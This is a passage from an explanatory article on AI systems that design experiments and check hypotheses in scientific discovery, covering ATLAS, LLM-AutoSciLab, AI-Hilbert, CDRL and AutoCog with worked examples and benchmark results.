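Between concentrations of 1 and 4, the gap never exceeds about 0.11. Even at the best concentration in that range, the chemist would need about 30 repeats to reduce the error of the average to a third of the gap. At a concentration of 20, the gap is 29 error bars wide, so a single measurement is enough. If the result is 8, refitting formula B won't make it match the data, because a power law that passes through the measured speeds at 1 and 20 gives 3.4 at a concentration of 4, which is five error bars too low.

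The same idea works with more than two formulas. *Active Learning in Symbolic Regression with Physical Constraints* (2023) uses query by committee, where the committee is the set of formulas on the Pareto front. The program compares the predictions of every pair of formulas at each possible measurement point, requests a measurement where they differ most, and then searches again with the new result. The paper notes that comparable studies got their best results on simple equations, which a program could find from fewer than ten points anyway, and weaker results on complex ones.

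### How ATLAS designs an experiment

In *ATLAS*, Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) used disagreement to design whole experiments, aiming to discover the rule a learner uses to make decisions. The learner repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward of 1 or 0. An experiment is a table, written in advance, of the reward each action would give on each trial.

The learners were simulated. One, a Q-learning program, keeps an estimate of how well each action pays. The other, a leaky actor-critic, keeps one estimate of how well things are going overall and a separate set of preferences among the actions. ATLAS had to work out these hidden rules from the learners' choices:

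1. ATLAS runs two random experiments and records the choices.
2. It trains many small neural networks to predict them. A complexity penalty, stronger in some networks than in others, shuts off connections that a network doesn't need. What remains is a simple diagram of how past choices and rewards lead to the next choice, so each network serves as a hypothesis about the mechanism.
3. It tests the networks' settings on experiments left out of training and draws a small group of networks, favouring those that predict well.
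4. It looks for the experiment on which this group disagrees most. Starting from a random table of 0s and 1s, it flips one entry at a time and keeps each flip that increases the disagreement, until no flip helps. It does this from 128 random tables and takes the best result.
5. It runs that experiment on the hidden learner, adds the choices to the data and goes back to step 2.

The measure of disagreement among $K$ networks is

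$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\ell_{ii}-\ell_{ij}\right)$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the average log-probability that network $j$ gives to choices simulated by network $i$. Take a single trial with two actions. If one network gives the first action a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, the disagreement is 0.44. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1.76. The measure therefore favours experiments on which the networks make confident and opposite predictions.

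After 100 experiments, ATLAS had recovered the correct structure in all eight runs for both learners. It took 1,000 experiments with random rewards to do as well. Éltető and colleagues also tried an expert design from research on rats, in which the chance of a reward drifts slowly. This design needed 1,000 experiments to match ATLAS on the Q-learning program and never matched it on the actor-critic. ATLAS's advantage was smaller on some other measures. For example, it took 500 random experiments to reproduce the Q-learning program's internal states as well as ATLAS did.

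Some of the designs were unlike anything a researcher would normally choose. To tell a medium-speed learner from a very slow one, the program rewarded one action for a while, then both, then the other, and left out a single reward partway through. The same omission appeared in all ten runs of the program.

These results are strong, but they come from simulated learners that each followed one fixed rule the networks could represent. A person may change strategy halfway through or use a rule that none of the networks closely approximates. ATLAS doesn't use reinforcement learning to generate its hypotheses, though an agent trained with a model-fit reward could supply the competing models in step 2.

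### Finding the right form, not just a close fit

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to equations. A small language model proposes many hypotheses, and a larger one organises them into a main candidate and its rivals. The program then runs experiments where the candidates' predictions differ most. Once one candidate stays stable when refitted to random resamples of the data, the program switches to experiments that improve that candidate's fit.

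The method was tested on NewtonBench, a set of simulated systems whose physical laws are altered so that a language model cannot simply recall the answer.

| Method | Numerically exact | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| PySR on a fixed dataset | 74.5% | 24.1% |
| Bayesian experimental design | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 81.5% | 67.6% |

PySR got the numbers right three times as often as it got the formula right. LLM-AutoSciLab also uses PySR to fit its equations, so its lead must come mostly from its hypotheses and its choice of experiments. Bayesian experimental design chooses experiments too, but it found fewer correct formulas than PySR did with fixed data, so choosing experiments isn't enough on its own.

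Results were more mixed on a second benchmark, which covered enzyme reactions. Bayesian experimental design found 78% of the easy laws and LLM-AutoSciLab found 56%, but LLM-AutoSciLab found 43% of the hard laws and Bayesian experimental design found none. All the experiments ran in simulators, and Kabra and colleagues say they did not fully model the noise, failures and costs of a physical laboratory.

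### When chosen experiments mislead

Letting theories guide the choice of experiments can also backfire. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated a community of scientists in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, and the simulated scientists who chose experiments at random developed the most accurate theories. In the Santa Fe Institute's *reassessing the scientific method*, Dubova explains that scientists guided by their theories collected a narrower set of data, saw fewer results that challenged those theories, and developed an "illusion of progress".

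This could happen in the enzyme example if the reaction also depends on acidity but neither formula includes it. Changing the acidity would then never change the difference between the formulas' predictions, so a program that chooses experiments by that difference would not deliberately vary it, whereas random experiments would vary it by chance. Éltető and colleagues acknowledge the danger, which is why they generate new networks with varied structures in every cycle. Running some experiments at random would be a sensible extra precaution. Dubova does not recommend giving up designed experiments, and ATLAS's results are a good reason to keep them.

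### Deriving a formula from known theory

Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, argue that programs now produce hypotheses faster than experts can check them. They want programs to do more of the checking, using formal logic to test whether a hypothesis follows from established theory or is at least consistent with it.

Kepler's third law makes a good example. For a planet on a circular orbit at distance $D$ from the Sun, Newton's law of gravity gives an acceleration $a$ with $aD^2=k$, where $k$ is a constant. Moving in a circle with period $P$ requires $aP^2=cD$, where $c$ is another constant. Multiplying the first law by $P^2$ and the second by $D^2$, and then subtracting, gives

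$$P^2\left(aD^2-k\right)-D^2\left(aP^2-cD\right)=cD^3-kP^2$$

Both brackets equal zero, so $cD^3=kP^2$, which is Kepler's law. The multipliers $P^2$ and $D^2$ act as a certificate, because anyone can confirm the result by multiplying out the line, without trusting the program that found it. The acceleration cancels, so nobody has to measure it. The formula with $\tanh$ that matched Kepler's six planets almost perfectly has no such derivation.

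AI-Hilbert, one of the systems that Cornelio and colleagues describe, searches for a formula and its multipliers together while fitting the data. It can only find polynomials and their ratios. Another system, AI-Descartes, allows more kinds of formula. It first finds candidates that fit the data, then uses a theorem prover to measure how far each candidate's predictions are from those of a formula that follows from the theory. It ranks the candidates by both this distance and their error on the data.

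Both systems need someone to write the theory down as axioms. Cornelio and colleagues point out that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, since even quantum mechanics and gravity conflict, and that biology relies less on explicit laws than physics does. Translating a theory into formal statements can also introduce mistakes.

Careful measurement is still necessary when a result agrees with theory. In 1924, the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams announced that the light of a star confirmed a prediction of general relativity. Both his measurements and his theoretical assumptions turned out to be flawed.

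### Learning a rule from each failure

A formal check can also guide a search while it is still running. AMBer, the system that builds theories of neutrinos, penalises its agent when a theory fails, but the penalty doesn't identify which choice was at fault. The agent can make the same mistake in thousands of other theories. Jha, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *CDRL*, added a step that finds the cause:

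1. The agent builds a theory one choice at a time. A neural network suggests choices, and a tree search looks ahead to where they might lead.
2. Before each choice, a logic program removes the options that would break a known rule.
3. The same physics software that AMBer uses evaluates the finished theory.
4. If the theory fails or duplicates another, an analysis program works out which choices were responsible and adds a rule against that combination. All the searches running in parallel share the rule.

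For example, the analysis program may remove the charges from a failed theory and find that the particles' other properties already prevent the theory from giving every particle a mass. Charges can only forbid interactions, not add them, so no set of charges can repair the theory. The new rule excludes that combination of properties, whatever the charges.

Other rules remove duplicates. Under the symmetry $Z_6$, an interaction is allowed if its charges add up to a multiple of 6. Charges of 2, 4 and 6 therefore allow the same interactions as charges of 1, 2 and 3 under $Z_3$, so the search needs to evaluate only one of the two sets.

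The table counts theories that passed AMBer's filter for fit and number of parameters.

| Symmetries | AMBer: passed / evaluated | CDRL: passed / evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| $A_4$ and $Z_4$ | 683 / 4 million | 1,090 / 1 million |
| $A_4$ and $Z_N$ | 1,394 / 4 million | 2,343 / 1 million |
| $T_{19}$ and $Z_4$ | 6,439 / 24 million | 7,019 / 6 million |

CDRL found more theories than AMBer with a quarter of the evaluations, which take up about 98% of the computing time. Jha and colleagues report a success rate 3 to 6.3 times AMBer's. The certificates account for much of this improvement. Without them, the success rate with $A_4$ and $Z_N$ fell from 0.19% to 0.03%, the same as AMBer's.

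The individual theories are no better supported than before, because the filter still allows seven free parameters for seven measurements. CDRL also found no theory with fewer parameters than AMBer's best. None of its theories exactly matched one of AMBer's, which suggests that both searches covered only a small part of the theories that would pass the filter. CDRL's theories were spread more evenly across the $Z_N$ symmetries, although its reward, unlike AMBer's, had no term favouring larger ones. This is further evidence that the most common symmetry in such a list depends on the search.

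Jha and colleagues also extracted 40 if-then rules from the agent's most confident choices. New runs that treated these rules as preferences, not prohibitions, found up to three times as many passing theories. The researchers warn that some rules may reflect how the agent searches rather than anything in physics.

### What if the known theory is wrong?

Later rewards can outweigh a penalty that makes a choice less likely, but a strict rule removes the choice permanently. This is a serious problem if the rule comes from a mistaken theory. In 1900, a theorem prover given the accepted physics would have verified $k_BT$ as the average energy of a vibrating object and rejected Max Planck's quantum formula, even though Planck's was better.

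AI-Descartes partly addresses this problem because it can compare rival sets of axioms and select the one most consistent with the data. It might have chosen correctly between classical and quantum axioms, but someone would have had to think of the quantum axioms first. AI-Hilbert can work with axioms that are incomplete or contradict each other. In such cases, it measures how far a formula is from being derivable from the axioms instead of simply rejecting it. A scientist could then treat a formula that fits the data well but is far from derivable as a reason to run an experiment.

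It makes sense for the search to strictly enforce CDRL's rules about duplicate charges, because they are arithmetic and no discovery in physics could overturn them. A rule that energy is conserved, or that nature has only certain forces, is a claim about the world that a discovery could overturn, so it is safer to use it as one consideration in ranking proposals.

Cornelio and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that rigid rules of method neither describe scientific progress nor make it possible. They also worry that AI could make science too uniform and leave less room for useful accidents such as Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin. This criticism applies mainly to checks that delete hypotheses rather than only rank them.

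### When every test is slow

In mathematics and program search, a computer can often check a candidate immediately and with very little computation. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast this with biology and medicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An agent in these fields has to learn from sparse, late and noisy feedback.

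Petersen and colleagues scored 2 million formulas in a single run. Testing that many proposals at one experiment a day would take about 5,500 years. An agent in biology therefore has to learn mostly from a faster proxy, such as a simulator or old data, and test only a few proposals in the laboratory.

A single laboratory result may also provide only weak evidence. Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and a test comes out positive 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One positive result raises the chance to 31%, a second to 64% and a third to 88%, if the tests' errors are independent. If each test takes a month, three months of work on one hypothesis still leave a 12% chance that it is false.

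An agent also has to make good use of the results it gets, and the evidence on whether agents do so is mixed. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) studies CRISPR screens, which alter many genes to find those with a particular effect. It cites one study in which several language-model agents did about equally well with or without experimental feedback, and another, by Wainrib and colleagues, in which sufficiently capable models benefited substantially. In the paper's own tests, feedback helped models from every family, but only modestly. AssayFormer, a model trained specifically to learn from earlier rounds, gained much more from feedback and found more of the relevant genes.

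Zitnik and colleagues propose that scientists choose which experiments to run, while AI reviews the hypotheses as results arrive and records which hypothesis led to each result. They report that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but say the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

### Has an experiment confirmed a proposal?

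No published experiment appears to have confirmed a new hypothesis from an agent trained with a fit reward. Albert proposed particles resembling the top quark and the Higgs boson, but physicists had discovered both long before. The nearest thing to a refutation came when the discrepancy between the muon's measured and predicted magnetism disappeared, which removed much of the reason for the theories that Wojcik, Eu and Everett's agent had built to explain it.

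The closest confirmed case is AutoCog, which Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*. AutoCog keeps or revises theories according to how well they match data, but it trains no policy. Its language-model agents start with two rival theories, written as programs. They design an experiment for which the theories predict different results, recruit people online to take part, and revise the theory that does worse. In a trial run with simulated participants who chose at random, AutoCog settled on theories of random choice and did not invent a pattern.

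In the main study, people chose between two products using ratings from experts of differing reliability. After ten experiments with 25 people each, AutoCog proposed that each extra rating point counts for less as the rating rises. Going from 0 to 1 should therefore matter more than going from 4 to 5.

Jagadish and colleagues publicly registered their predictions and analysis, then tested this on new participants. When one product had a one-point advantage at the low end of the scale and the other had a one-point advantage at the high end, people chose the product with the low-end advantage 58% of the time. A theory that treats all points alike predicts 50%. The new theory also matched people's choices better than each of three standard theories on trials where the two made opposite predictions.

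A third prediction was that people's preferences would weaken if all the ratings rose by the same amount. The share choosing the favoured product fell from 77.4% to 74.5%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −0.3 to 6.1 percentage points, so the evidence for this prediction is weak.

The confirmation has two limits. As Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge, diminishing sensitivity is already central to prospect theory, a well-known account of how people make decisions. AutoCog also produced a second theory, in which people only check whether each rating reaches some threshold, and its average error in the original experiments matched the first theory's to three decimal places. The follow-up did not compare the two directly. With a threshold of 1, the second theory also predicts that going from 0 to 1 matters more than going from 4 to 5. Deciding between them would take another experiment,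 using ratings for which their predictions differ.
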